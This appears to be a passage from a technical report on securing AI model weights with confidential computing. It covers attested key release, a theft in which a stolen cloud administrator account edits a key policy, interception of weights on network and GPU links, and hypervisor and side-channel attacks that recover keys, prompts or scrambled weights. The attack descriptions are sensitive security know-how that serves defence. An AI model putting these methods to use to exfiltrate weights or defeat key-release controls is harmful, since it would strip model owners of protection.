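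A server that is already running version 1 has its key and doesn't need to request it again, so the owner could withdraw approval of version 1 as soon as version 2 is working. But if version 2 then proved faulty, the owner would have no approved version to go back to. It would be natural for a company to keep version 1 approved for a few days, when details of its flaw may be spreading.

Old firmware creates the same problem. A thief who controls a server could run the latest serving image on firmware that leaves a known processor flaw unpatched. The policy therefore needs a minimum firmware version as well as a list of approved images, and the owner has to raise that minimum after each relevant security update.

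An approval can also cover more software than the owner intended. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* gives an example from Kubernetes, a system that starts and manages groups of containers called pods. The company runs several pods inside one confidential VM. The attestation covers only the software present when the VM starts, and the containers arrive later, so two pods running different programs have the same attestation. A key service that relied on the attestation alone would let one pod fetch another's key. To prevent this, Confidential AI gives each workload its own identity and binds that identity to the attestation.

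For a model as large as the one-terabyte example, a simpler answer is probably to put only the serving software in the VM and measure all of it at launch.

### Editing the policy

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a theft that avoids attestation. In their example, the model owner uses Amazon's cloud, AWS, and its built-in key service. A thief takes over the owner's AWS administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket and looks up which key protects them. The key's policy allows only the attested image to use it, but the administrator account can edit the policy, so the thief adds a rule allowing their own login. The service then unwraps the data key for the thief, who can decrypt the weights on an ordinary computer.

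This theft never involves a TEE, so strong isolation and careful attestation checks don't prevent it. It could also be quick, because downloading a terabyte over a 10-gigabit connection takes about 13 minutes and unwrapping the data key takes a single request. The thief could then restore the old policy.

A thief can get such an account by tricking an employee, compromising a workstation, finding a leaked access token or recruiting an insider, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. The risk extends to the account of anyone who can edit the policy, even if that account has no permission to decrypt.

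Where the owner hosts the key service affects who could get it to release the key. The cloud company's own service is the most convenient choice and may already support attestation, but it puts the encrypted file, the key and the policy within reach of one administrator account. The cloud company also has access to the service, which weakens any promise that it can't read the weights.

The owner can instead run a key service on its own machine, perhaps with a different cloud company. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that this "eliminates the risk of policy edits by a threat actor", which seems too strong. A stolen AWS account would no longer be enough, but the owner's service also has administrators, and a thief can steal their accounts. The owner must also protect the keys, secure an outside network connection and write the code that checks attestations. A small company could easily do this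 worse than a large cloud provider.

The remaining option is to run the key service inside a TEE, as RAND's rule about keys requires and as Confidential AI does, so that an administrator can't read the key from the service's memory. On systems that give a TEE no persistent storage, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the service running permanently, with the key in encrypted memory. Unless another TEE holds a copy of the key, a crash could then destroy it and leave the owner without access to the weights.

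A TEE protects the key from being read, but a thief can still get the service to misuse it. If an administrator can send the service a new policy, a thief who steals the administrator's account can do so too, much as on AWS. The owner could prevent this by building the policy into the service's measured image. But then approving a new serving image would mean replacing the key service too, and the old service would need a safe way to pass its key to the new one.

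### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open format for key-release policies. It is meant for models that run on infrastructure their builders do not control. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the release consists of a developer-preview specification, a Python software kit and a public set of 91 tests.

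The manifest is a file that identifies a particular set of weights. It lists the hardware evidence that the key service must require and the approved measurements of the serving image. The model's builder and the custodian, which runs the key service, both sign it. The exchange follows the steps above, with a single-use challenge and a reply that only the attested software can decrypt.

The two signatures partly address the AWS example, because a thief with the custodian's administrator account can't properly sign a new policy without the builder's signing key. But the thief could create a different manifest and sign it with two keys of their own. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, explains that the key service must therefore be set in advance to accept one particular manifest. This protection fails if the stolen account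 can change that setting or replace the key service's software.

Most public evidence so far concerns the format's logic. When Siddique ran the demonstration with two requests, the program released a key for the one with an approved measurement and refused the one with a changed measurement. But the attestations were synthetic and the key was a placeholder. Pogorelec notes that the whole demonstration runs in one ordinary Python process, so there is no isolation for an attacker to break.

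The 91 tests pass, but they use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on GPU evidence. Siddique calls them a self-test rather than independent certification. OPAQUE also says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers. Those runs are better evidence that the format works with real hardware, but they do not show how well a deployed key service would resist a thief.

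### Making an authorisation harder to misuse

Requiring two people to approve a policy change defends against a stolen administrator account, but only if no single account can turn the requirement off. For example, each approver could keep a signing key on a separate hardware device, and the key service could refuse any policy without both signatures. A rule that exists only in the company's procedures, or in a setting that one administrator controls, would not stop the thief in the AWS example.

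Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend logging every use of the key service. This should work well for a large model with few servers, because legitimate requests are rare. If the two servers in the example restart once a week, the service releases the key 104 times a year, always at expected times, so an extra request at another time would stand out. The log has to be stored where the administrator account can't delete it. Even a perfect log only reveals the theft after the thief has the key.

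For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a server needs to load the weights. If servers restart once a week and the restart takes half an hour, the service is reachable about 0.3 per cent of the time. A thief would have to act during that half hour or bring the service online. Keeping the service offline is less practical for a company that adds and removes servers throughout the day as demand changes.

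The Weight Custody Manifest instead makes authorisations expire. The serving software must renew its permission at set intervals or stop serving and wipe the key from memory. This lets an owner cut off a server that is still running a withdrawn image. But it works only if the software follows these rules, so it can't recover a key from a thief who has already taken over the inference server. Siddique also cautions that a change of state in a Python program does not prove that the key is gone from memory.

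Frequent renewal conflicts with keeping the key service offline, because servers must reach it each time they renew. An owner with two servers in a well-guarded data centre might do better with an offline service and rare, closely watched key releases. Renewal makes more sense for a model spread across many customers' sites, where the owner may need to withdraw access at short notice.

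## Can weights be intercepted on the network or between chips?

A thief who can't get the key could try to copy the weights while they move between machines or chips. Confidential computing closes this route wherever the weights travel encrypted from one TEE to another. The route stays open on any link the operator leaves unencrypted. Encryption slows the service down, so operators have a reason to leave some links unencrypted.

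Besides the link between processor and GPU inside a server, there are four paths to check. Some carry the weights themselves, while others carry mostly intermediate results, the numbers a model calculates while turning a prompt into an answer.

| Journey | What travels | What encrypts it |
|---|---|---|
| Storage to server | The whole weights file | The owner's software, before upload |
| Server to server | Mostly intermediate results, sometimes weights | Software in the confidential VMs, if the operator sets it up |
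| GPU to GPU | Mostly intermediate results, sometimes weights | The GPUs, on newer models |
| Trainer to inference servers | A complete new set of weights | The trainer's software, if the operator sets it up |

### Downloading the weights

Weights are encrypted twice when they travel over the cable from storage to server. TLS encrypts the connection, and the data key encrypts the file. An eavesdropper who broke TLS would still have only the encrypted file, which is what a disk thief gets. The image decrypts that file only inside the TEE.

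TLS alone would be much weaker, because it protects data only as far as the program at the end of the connection. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the TEE has no network connection of its own, and ordinary programs on the host carry its traffic. If the owner stored the weights unencrypted and the TLS connection ended in one of those programs, anyone who controlled the host could copy the weights before they reached the TEE. Extending the connection into the TEE would fix that, but the storage company could still read the file. Encrypting the file solves both problems.

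### Between two servers

In the one-terabyte example, each server downloads and decrypts its own half of the model, so no weights have to pass between the servers. After running its layers, the first server sends the second a list of numbers for each token. If each list has 8,000 numbers of two bytes each, the first server sends 16 kilobytes per token, or 40 megabytes per second at 2,500 tokens per second.

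Some operators send weights between servers, for example to load a new server from a running one instead of from slower storage. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes data-centre networks that carry pieces of models and intermediate results.

GPU confidential mode does not encrypt traffic between GPUs in different servers from end to end. In ordinary clusters, a network card can read GPU memory directly using GPUDirect RDMA, but NVIDIA lists this technique as incompatible with confidential computing. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes data going instead from the first GPU to its server's processor, across the network to the other server's processor, and then to the second GPU. The first GPU's encryption ends inside the first confidential VM. From there to the second VM, the data is protected only if software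 in the VMs encrypts it. Otherwise, anyone who controls either host or a network switch can read it.

Encrypting the link between servers takes little compute if they divide the model's layers between them. Asad and Grunseid put the limit for one processor core at about 13.9 gigabytes of AES encryption per second, so encrypting 40 megabytes per second would use about 0.3 per cent of a core.

Other ways of dividing the model need far more traffic. For example, an operator might put half the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on each server. If every token's numbers went to the other server and back at each of 60 layers, the traffic would be 120 times greater, at 4.8 gigabytes per second. Each exchange would also hold up the next layer, so losing direct transfers would slow the model much more. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, and the size of this slowdown is unclear.

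A newer standard called TDISP may eventually restore direct transfers by letting a confidential VM accept a GPU and a network card into its protected environment. It works alongside a form of link encryption called IDE. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, warns that flaws in IDE may let an attacker with physical or low-level access make a receiver accept stale or corrupted data. This threatens the data's integrity but would not in itself reveal any weights.

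### Between GPUs

GPUs in the same server exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection. Whether confidential mode encrypts NVLink depends on the generation of chip.

| Generation | GPUs protected together | GPU-to-GPU traffic | Direct GPU transfers between servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100), full confidential mode | 1 | None | Blocked |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe mode | 8 | Unencrypted | Blocked |
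| Blackwell (B200) | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Blocked |
| Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) | 72 | Encrypted | Outside the protection NVIDIA describes |

NVIDIA left NVLink, the connection between GPUs, unencrypted in Hopper's Protected PCIe mode for speed. NVIDIA's introduction to the mode places NVLink outside the trust boundary, which means the GPUs should encrypt data that crosses it. But Hopper GPUs would have to pass the data through their copy engines to encrypt it, which can slow some workloads, so the mode treats NVLink as trusted.

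According to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a physical attacker could capture this data, but it would be difficult. NVLink is proprietary, so equipment to decode it is hard to find. The attacker would probably also have to modify the circuit board, and tapping the link might cause errors or slowdowns that someone notices. A remote intruder has even less chance, because Protected PCIe assigns all eight GPUs and the switches between them to one confidential VM.

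Whether a successful NVLink tap captures the weights depends on how the serving software loads the model. If one GPU receives the weights and passes them to the others, they cross NVLink in readable form. Jain and colleagues cite the earlier Hermes attack, which reconstructed a neural network exactly from recorded traffic between a processor and a GPU, so readable weights on a link are a realistic target. If each GPU receives its own share of the weights from the processor, the tap captures only intermediate results.

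Intermediate results can also help an eavesdropper reconstruct weights. Someone who saw the numbers going into and out of a single table of weights could in principle recover the table with school algebra. For y = Wx, where x has 8,000 numbers, 8,000 independent examples are enough to solve for W. In real traffic, several tables and some non-linear steps usually lie between one exchange and the next, so the eavesdropper would have to train an imitation of each stage on the recorded data. That might be easier than imitating a model from its published answers, but it would take research and the result would be uncertain, whereas intercepting readable weights gives an exact copy.

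Blackwell GPUs have encryption circuits built into NVLink. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a mode that encrypts NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs in one confidential VM. NVIDIA's software release that same month still allowed only one Blackwell GPU per VM. A user later confirmed in another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, that eight B200s were working with NVLink encryption.

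Newer GPUs also have more memory. Asad and Grunseid found 183 gigabytes usable on each B200, so a server with eight holds 1,464 gigabytes. The one-terabyte model fits with 464 gigabytes to spare, so its owner no longer has to protect a link to a second server. The GPUs encrypt the links between them within the server. Kimi K3's 1.56-terabyte file would still be too big for one server.

Rubin extends the protected area to a whole rack. NVIDIA describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as a single security domain covering 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections among them. The rack has 20.7 TB of GPU memory (CRN Asia, *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*), enough to hold several copies of the largest models mentioned in this report. Traffic between racks still leaves the domain, so the operator has to encrypt it separately.

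### Sending new weights from the trainer

Weight updates are probably the most exposed transfer, because the complete model may cross the network repeatedly and an eavesdropper needs only one copy. In reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, inference servers generate the answers and a trainer adjusts the weights, then sends them back to the servers for the next round. If the trainer sends out the one-terabyte model every ten minutes, 144 terabytes cross the network each day.

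The trainer can encrypt each version before sending it, just as the owner encrypts a finished model. At 13.9 gigabytes per second, one processor core would take about 72 seconds to encrypt a terabyte, and eight cores would take about nine. Confidential mode also slows loading the weights onto the GPUs. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, the encrypted path to a GPU carried between 3.5 and about 10 gigabytes per second, compared with 51.6 without confidential mode. With 125 gigabytes per GPU, loading would take 12 to 36 seconds instead of about 2.5. The delay hardly matters for a monthly release, but it would be noticeable in a ten-minute training cycle.

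Frequent updates also make the key service harder to monitor. A thief's extra request is harder to notice when every server requests a new key every ten minutes than when there are only two requests a week. The servers could use one key for a whole training run, but then a thief who got that key could read every version of the weights from that run.

Sending only the changes to the weights would reduce the traffic, but the changes need encryption too. If the company is fine-tuning a public model, an eavesdropper can download the original and add the changes to it.

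Encrypting the updates does not protect weights on a trainer that runs outside a TEE. Asad and Grunseid trained two models on a server with eight B200s in confidential mode and found that each training step took 10 to 13 per cent longer. With 8-bit arithmetic, one of the models took 24 per cent longer. Training a leading model takes many such servers, and losing direct transfers between them could add considerably to the slowdown.

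### What encryption costs

Asad and Grunseid's benchmark is the most detailed public measurement of confidential mode on Blackwell. They ran each workload with confidential mode on and off, using the same disks and GPUs, on one machine with two Intel processors and eight B200s. Both work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, so they have an interest in reporting low overhead, but they also published the unflattering results.

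| Workload | Throughput lost in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| One GPU, standard serving software | 34–39% |
| One GPU, modified software, a different model | About 1% or less in most tests |
| 229-billion-weight model on four GPUs, long answers | 1.5% |
| Same model on eight GPUs, long answers | 2.8–3.6% |
| Same model on eight GPUs, short answers | 14.4% |

The large loss in the first row comes from moving data between the processor and the GPU. Serving software normally reads each new token back from the GPU while the GPU starts on the next one. In confidential mode, the GPU had to wait for the read to finish. Moving the read to a separate worker program removed nearly all of the delay.

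Sending instructions to the GPU also takes longer, because the channel that carries them is encrypted. Each instruction took about 12 microseconds more than usual. In one test the software sent about 185 of them for each step of the answer, which adds up to:

185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

A step that normally took 4.5 milliseconds took 6.8. Software can avoid most of this slowdown by recording the whole sequence of instructions and sending it all at once. In a simplified test, doing so cut the time for a step in confidential mode from 2.4 times normal to 1.04 times.

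NVLink encryption causes most of the performance loss that remains when using several GPUs. It slowed joint operations among GPUs by about 10 per cent. No software setting can change that, so operators can only reduce the loss by sending less data over the link. Using four GPUs instead of eight roughly halved the loss and kept 94 per cent of the throughput. The relative slowdown is greater for short answers because the GPUs exchange a lot of data while processing the prompt, and a short answer provides less generation time over which to spread that delay.

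NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports similar results, with throughput losses of 1 to 7.5 per cent on eight-GPU B300 hardware. The advertised 98 per cent of normal speed is therefore close to the best case. Services that often switch between models lose more speed because they repeatedly load weights over the encrypted path. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) tested this on an H100 in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* and found throughput 45 to 70 per cent higher with confidential mode off.

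An operator who tries confidential mode with standard software might therefore get a poor impression of its performance. A service that runs on 1,000 GPUs would need about 640 more to handle the same traffic at a 39 per cent loss, but only 31 more at a 3 per cent loss. Jain and colleagues write that most inference runs without confidential computing because of the added delay, which they put at roughly 10 to 20 per cent. The newer benchmarks suggest that a well-tuned service can do better.

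The operator may also be tempted to leave the slowest link unprotected, since this makes the service faster and nothing visibly breaks. But Jain and colleagues point out that a single machine outside the protected environment is enough to break the chain of protection. An owner can guard against this by building encrypted connections into the measured serving image and making the key-release policy require the right GPU mode.

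### What sizes and timing reveal

Encryption hides the contents of messages but usually not their size or timing. The size of the download reveals roughly how large the model is. The size of the messages between servers might show how many numbers the model uses for each token, and their timing might show how busy the service is and when it receives an update.

Activity on a shared NVLink connection can also leak information. Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues (2025) showed that a program without special permissions could identify which application was running on another GPU by measuring congestion on the link. But the attacker needs a GPU on the same connection, and in the one-terabyte example all eight GPUs in each server belong to the model's owner.

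None of this reveals the weights. The length of AES-GCM output depends on the length of the data it encrypts, not on the values, so two models of the same shape produce downloads of the same size even if every weight differs. The eavesdropper might learn a few dozen facts about the model's design, but not the values of its trillion weights.

Zhang and colleagues also used congestion to send data deliberately from one GPU to another, at 33 kilobits per second. At that rate, sending a terabyte would take nearly eight years, and the sender would need a program that could already read the weights.

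## Can a compromised hypervisor read the weights?

A thief who finds the network links encrypted might attack the server that runs the model. On an ordinary rented server, controlling the hypervisor is enough to copy the weights, either from the virtual machine's memory or from the GPUs. Gu and colleagues explain that an administrator on the host can freely read and change an ordinary GPU's memory and control registers (small storage cells that hold its settings). In the one-terabyte example, the thief could copy about 500 gigabytes from the GPUs in each server while the model kept answering customers.

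On a fully patched server, confidential VMs and GPU confidential mode stop a compromised hypervisor from reading the weights. A thief who controls the hypervisor would need a flaw in the isolation, and researchers keep finding such flaws, mostly in the processor.

### How the weights reach the GPU

The processor gives each confidential VM its own memory encryption key and keeps that key from the hypervisor. Circuits in the processor encrypt the VM's data on its way to the memory chips and decrypt it on its way back. On Intel TDX, a hypervisor that tries to read this memory gets only zeros, according to *TDXRay* by Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues. On AMD SEV-SNP, it can read the encrypted bytes, which gives an attacker slightly more information.

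When a GPU starts in confidential mode, it agrees on a secret with NVIDIA's driver inside the VM. Gu and colleagues found that on an H100, the two sides derive 44 keys from this secret. Of these, 32 belong to the eight copy engines, which move large blocks of data. Each engine has four keys, one per direction for the driver and one per direction for ordinary programs.

By design, the weights are encrypted with a copy engine's key while they are in the bounce buffer, which the host can read. The copy engine checks each block for tampering before decrypting it into a protected region of GPU memory. Once one of the GPU's computing units has accessed that region, the hardware blocks the unit from using any memory outside it.

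A firewall in the GPU stops the host from reading the protected region or most of the registers. The buffer is necessary because the GPU can't read the VM's private memory directly. According to Gu and colleagues, the release notes for version 590 of NVIDIA's driver show that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs still work this way.

### What the host can still see

In a study first posted in July 2025, Gu and colleagues from IBM and Ohio State University also tested how well this design hides data from the host. Their server had AMD processors and eight H100s, but they tested only one GPU because the server's software allowed only one per confidential VM.

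The first test covered the registers, which occupy a 16-megabyte range of addresses on an H100. A program read the whole range four bytes at a time, in about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94 per cent of the reads returned a value other than zero. With it on, 99.78 per cent returned zero, 0.19 per cent returned an error, and only 1,042 reads, or 0.02 per cent, returned any other value.

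NVIDIA doesn't publish what most of its registers do, so an outsider can't tell whether those 1,042 matter. The host needs some of them to manage the GPU. Gu and colleagues asked NVIDIA to explain what the exposed registers do and why they must stay readable. The scan only read registers, so it doesn't show which ones the host can change.

The team then traced how data moves between the VM and the GPU, and identified six paths.

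| Path | What it carries | What the host could see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | Commands from the driver, and replies | Message headers and queue positions |
| Transfers through the control processor | Small blocks of data | Timing that distinguishes 4,096-byte blocks from much smaller ones |
| Memory faults | Error reports | A pointer that moves with each new error |
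| Unified memory | Instructions for managing memory across processor and GPU | Queue positions and signals on the channel that sets up the others |
| Memory scrubbing | Instructions to erase freed GPU memory | The instructions, and the signals that report completion |
| CUDA | Programs, prompts and model weights | Unknown |

On the first five paths, the host could see metadata about the GPU's activity, but the study found no leak of weights or prompts. An attacker could tell when the driver sent a command and sometimes guess its type. By changing queue positions, the attacker might also make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands, but their contents stayed encrypted.

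Memory scrubbing probably matters most to an owner of weights, because it erases old data before the GPU reuses the memory. The GPU checks a signature on each erase instruction, so the host can't alter one unnoticed. But the host can tamper with the completion signal, which might lead the driver to treat memory as erased before it is. Gu and colleagues did not recover any data this way. The GPU also wipes its memory during a reset, before the host can see the contents.

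The weights themselves travel through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs. The team could not inspect this path properly because much of the code is closed. They saw CUDA fetch the copy engines' keys and call standard encryption functions, which fits the design, but they call their account of what happens next "reasoned speculation". In their conference slides, they conclude that confidential mode "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it". For the weights, the claim about bulk data is an inference from the design.

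The study also leaves out traffic between GPUs, and the GPU's own firmware is closed. The team reported all its findings to NVIDIA.

### Making the VM malfunction

The confidential VM controls the GPU, so a thief who takes over the VM can also get the weights. If the thief already has the encrypted weight file and the data key is still in the VM's memory, they need to steal only the key.

Some attacks do this without reading the VM's memory at first. They make the VM malfunction in a useful way, for example by accepting a wrong password. Zhang, Gerlach and colleagues, in *CacheWarp*, described an early case in 2024. A malicious hypervisor could discard selected recent changes to an AMD confidential VM's memory, so that the VM carried on with old values. AMD issued microcode updates for its Zen 3 processors and fixed the problem on Zen 4. (Microcode is a layer of instructions inside the processor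 that the manufacturer can update.)

StackWarp, which became public in January 2026, affects AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5. It targets the stack, where a program keeps temporary values and the address to return to when it finishes a subtask. The stack pointer marks the program's current place in the stack. Simultaneous multithreading (SMT) lets a processor core run two streams of instructions at once. Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues found in *StackWarp* that when a hypervisor used one stream and a confidential VM used the other, the hypervisor could move the VM's stack pointer by up to 640 bytes. The VM might then read the wrong value or return to the wrong place in its program.

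They demonstrated four attacks:

- recovering an RSA private key from a single faulty signature
- logging in through the remote-access program OpenSSH without the right password
- gaining administrator rights through the `sudo` command
- running code in the core of the VM's operating system, which worked in all ten attempts.

None of the four demonstrations stole model weights, but the last would expose everything in the VM. It started with the attacker already running an ordinary program inside the VM. A stripped-down serving image with no remote login and no other users would prevent several of these demonstrations, but the flaw would remain, and a determined attacker might find another way to use it.

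StackWarp requires control of the hypervisor and works only when SMT is on. Turning SMT off stops the attack but reduces performance somewhat. AMD also has a setting that keeps a core's other hardware thread idle while a confidential VM runs, and the attestation report shows whether the setting is on. Zhang and colleagues could not test it because the standard Linux hypervisor did not yet support it. They ran the same search on an Intel TDX server and found no equivalent flaw.

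AMD has fixed StackWarp in microcode. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* gives 14 July 2025 as the fix's release date for current server processors and lists the microcode version that an attestation should show once the fix is installed.

AMD has since addressed other isolation flaws that an attacker needs administrator rights on the host to exploit. AMD's *Stale Translation Lookaside Buffer (TLB) Entry Vulnerability* describes a bug that could make a confidential VM use another VM's records of where data sits in memory. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists fixes from late November and December 2025. AMD scored both flaws as affecting integrity but not confidentiality. Integrity flaws may still expose secrets, though, since StackWarp also starts by corrupting the VM's state and can end with a stolen private key.

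### Malicious interrupts

A hypervisor can also attack a confidential VM through interrupts, the signals that make a processor stop what it is doing and handle an event. The VM needs some interrupts to work, so it can't refuse them all.

Two attacks from 2024, Heckler and WeSee, exploited this on AMD's confidential VMs. As Zhang and colleagues describe, Heckler sent an interrupt that the VM treated as a request from one of its own programs, which changed values the VM was working with. WeSee forged a signal specific to SEV-SNP to make the VM copy data between its private state and memory it shares with the host. This could leak data directly or insert the attacker's code.

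Zhang and colleagues say that fixes now exist for these attacks. Filtering interrupts would not stop StackWarp, which doesn't use any.

### Malicious microcode

EntrySign, a flaw disclosed in 2025, undermines the isolation at the microcode level. An AMD processor should accept a microcode update only if AMD has signed it, but its signature check had a weakness. AMD warns that an attacker with administrator rights on the host could load malicious microcode and compromise the confidentiality and integrity of a SEV-SNP guest.

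This kind of flaw is serious for weights because the attacker can change the behaviour of the chip that is supposed to keep the hypervisor out. A cautious serving image offers little protection against that. AMD rated the flaw 7.2 out of 10 and sent fixes to server manufacturers, who supply them to customers as updates to the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server.

Intel's design relies on a different trusted component, the TDX module, which is Intel-signed software that sits between the hypervisor and the confidential VMs. Google notes that two earlier reviews, one by Google and Intel and the other by Microsoft and Intel, found vulnerabilities in TDX. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes a toolkit the reviewers built to test the module on real hardware and the proof-of-concept exploits they wrote as they found bugs.

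The reviewers also used Google's Gemini to search the module's code. The code depends on very little outside software, so they could give the model whole sections at a time. Such tools should help Intel find its mistakes sooner, but a well-funded thief can use them too.

### Watching memory without reading it

A hypervisor that can't read a VM's memory may still be able to see which parts of it the VM uses. The VM and the hypervisor share the processor's caches, which hold recently used data, and the hypervisor still helps manage the VM's memory. Hornetz and colleagues combined several such leaks on Intel TDX to record which 64-byte blocks of memory a VM accessed.

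They used these records to recover customers' prompts. Before a language model processes a prompt, a program called a tokeniser looks up each piece of text in a table, and the location of the entry depends on the text. By watching the lookups, the attackers could tell what the customer had typed. In tests with 500 questions, they recovered 287 prompts perfectly from Meta's Llama 3.2 and 316 from Google's Gemma 3. Preparing the attack took about six hours and thousands of test prompts, but after that the attack needed each customer's prompt to pass through the tokeniser only once.

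The attack doesn't recover weights. A tokeniser's memory accesses depend on the words in the prompt, but multiplying by a table of weights usually means reading the whole table in the same order, whatever numbers it contains. In the one-terabyte example, the multiplication also happens on the GPUs, so it can't be observed through the processor's caches.

Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds that software inside the TEE can prevent this type of attack by following Intel's guidance, and announces no patch. Hornetz and colleagues tested one such defence, a lookup table that produces the same pattern of memory accesses for every word. Lookups took 52 to 369 times longer, but still only microseconds per token. The larger concern for an owner of weights is other software in the serving image, such as encryption code that handles the data key. Hornetz and colleagues also recovered an AES key from an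 old implementation that looks up values in tables.

### Recovering weights from side channels

A few researchers have recovered weights from a TEE by watching it run. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on small neural networks inside Intel SGX, an older type of TEE that protects a single program. Their attacker controlled the operating system and could interrupt the program after every instruction.

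The attack relies on shortcuts in ordinary mathematical software. Each neuron in a neural network multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the total through an activation function. Some of these functions calculate an exponential. If the total is above about 88.72, the exponential is too large for the usual number format, so the software stops the calculation early. An attacker can detect this by counting instructions.

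Suppose a neuron has one input x, one secret weight w and no bias. The attacker adjusts x until the software just starts to give up early. If that happens at 3.2164, then:

w = 88.72168 ÷ 3.2164 ≈ 27.58

A real neuron has several weights and a bias, so the attacker finds several such tipping points and solves the resulting equations together.

The main test network predicted insurance costs from 11 inputs. Its first layer had 100 neurons, each with 11 weights and a bias, or 1,200 numbers in total. Spielman and colleagues recovered all 1,200. With 20 search steps per number, the average error was below 1 per cent, though at least one value was badly wrong. The recovery took 24,000 runs of the network (12 × 100 × 20), plus some for calibration.

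The attack did not recover either test network completely. In the insurance network, it targeted only the first layer, which holds a little over half of the network's roughly 2,200 numbers. In a smaller network trained to multiply, it recovered the 12 numbers in the first layer but only partial information about the second. The attacker can choose the first layer's inputs freely but has much less control over what reaches later layers.

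HyperTheft, from 2024, used a different leak. AMD's memory encryption turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted bytes, so a hypervisor that can read those bytes can see when a value changes or returns. HyperTheft used such traces to generate weights that made a copied network behave much like the original, without recovering the exact numbers. Zhang and colleagues say that such leaks remain unfixed on SEV-SNP and affect only confidentiality, though confidentiality is what the owner of model weights needs. They add that software in the VM can defend against the leaks.

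Neither method looks practical against the one-terabyte model. If each of its trillion weights needed 20 runs, and the service handled 1,000 runs a second, Spielman and colleagues' attack would take more than 600 years. Their attacker can also feed in any number, whereas a language model's customer can only choose from a fixed list of tokens. Spielman and colleagues acknowledge that adjusting inputs to a standard range, as language models do repeatedly, could limit the attack to partial recovery. Both attacks also watch calculations on the CPU, but the large model runs on GPUs.

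Small models that run entirely on a processor, such as those that detect fraud or make trading decisions, are more exposed. Newer TEEs don't necessarily prevent the close observation that Spielman and colleagues relied on. Intel changed TDX to stop attackers from interrupting a VM after every instruction, but *TDXploit*, by Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues (2025), describes a way around the change that worked with more than 99.99 per cent accuracy.

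Spielman and colleagues recommend that developers write machine-learning software as carefully as encryption software, so that its steps don't depend on secret values. They found that popular libraries vary widely in how well they do this, and that one function was safe or unsafe depending on a compiler setting.

### Scrambled weights outside the TEE

Some designs avoid the need for a confidential GPU by scrambling most of the weights and keeping them on an ordinary GPU, which does most of the arithmetic. A small TEE holds the secret needed to use the scrambled weights. This is attractive for phones and other devices whose GPUs have no confidential mode.

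In one such design, TransLinkGuard, the scrambling puts the weights in a secret order. The TEE has to rearrange the numbers it sends to the GPU in the same way, and an observer who compared them before and after could work out the order. The TEE therefore adds random noise first. With a for the numbers, m for the noise and W for a table of weights, and leaving out the rearrangement, the GPU calculates:

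(a + m)W = aW + mW

The TEE then subtracts mW to get the answer it needs.

But the TEE has to know mW, and working it out from scratch means doing the very multiplication it wanted the GPU to do. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, found that this took over 70 milliseconds per layer for the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3. With 32 layers, each token would take more than two seconds. A faster approach is to prepare a few noise patterns in advance, along with their products with W, and mix them in new random proportions each time. With ten patterns:

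m = α₁n₁ + α₂n₂ + … + α₁₀n₁₀

The random-looking mixture can vary in only ten directions, while the numbers it is supposed to hide can vary in 14,336. An attacker who collects enough samples can identify those ten directions, filter out the noise, and recover the secret order from the remaining signal.

For the 8-billion-weight model, recovering one layer's secret order took about 6.2 minutes. At that rate, the whole model would take a little over three hours, plus time to recover a second, smaller secret in each layer. The rebuilt model scored 82.34 per cent on a mathematics test, the same as the original, and ran at 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected version that customers use.

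A model's size offers little protection, because how long the attack takes depends on the width of the layer rather than the total number of weights. The attack took about 101 minutes on one layer of a 405-billion-weight Llama model. Using more noise patterns only lengthens the attack in proportion to their number. Generating fresh noise for every calculation would stop it, but the customer would wait 187 seconds for the first token instead of 3.6.

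Saini and colleagues tested the attack on simulations of the protocols. They also attacked a version of TransLinkGuard that uses noise prepared in advance, which they argue any practical version would need. A slower version with fresh noise would resist this particular attack. Patching the processor would not help, because the attack works even if the TEE has no flaws.

Partial shielding is weaker than a confidential GPU because the thief starts with every weight, in scrambled form, and lacks only the information needed to put them in order. With a confidential GPU, the host has only strongly encrypted weights and takes no part in the calculation. Scrambling is especially risky for a model fine-tuned from a public one. Saini and colleagues cite earlier attacks that worked by comparing the scrambled weights with the public original.

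### Who installs the patches

The firm that runs a server normally installs its processor updates, so a thief who controls the host could skip them. The owner of the weights can't rely on the hypervisor's report that the processor is up to date, so the key-release policy has to set a minimum version for microcode as well as firmware.

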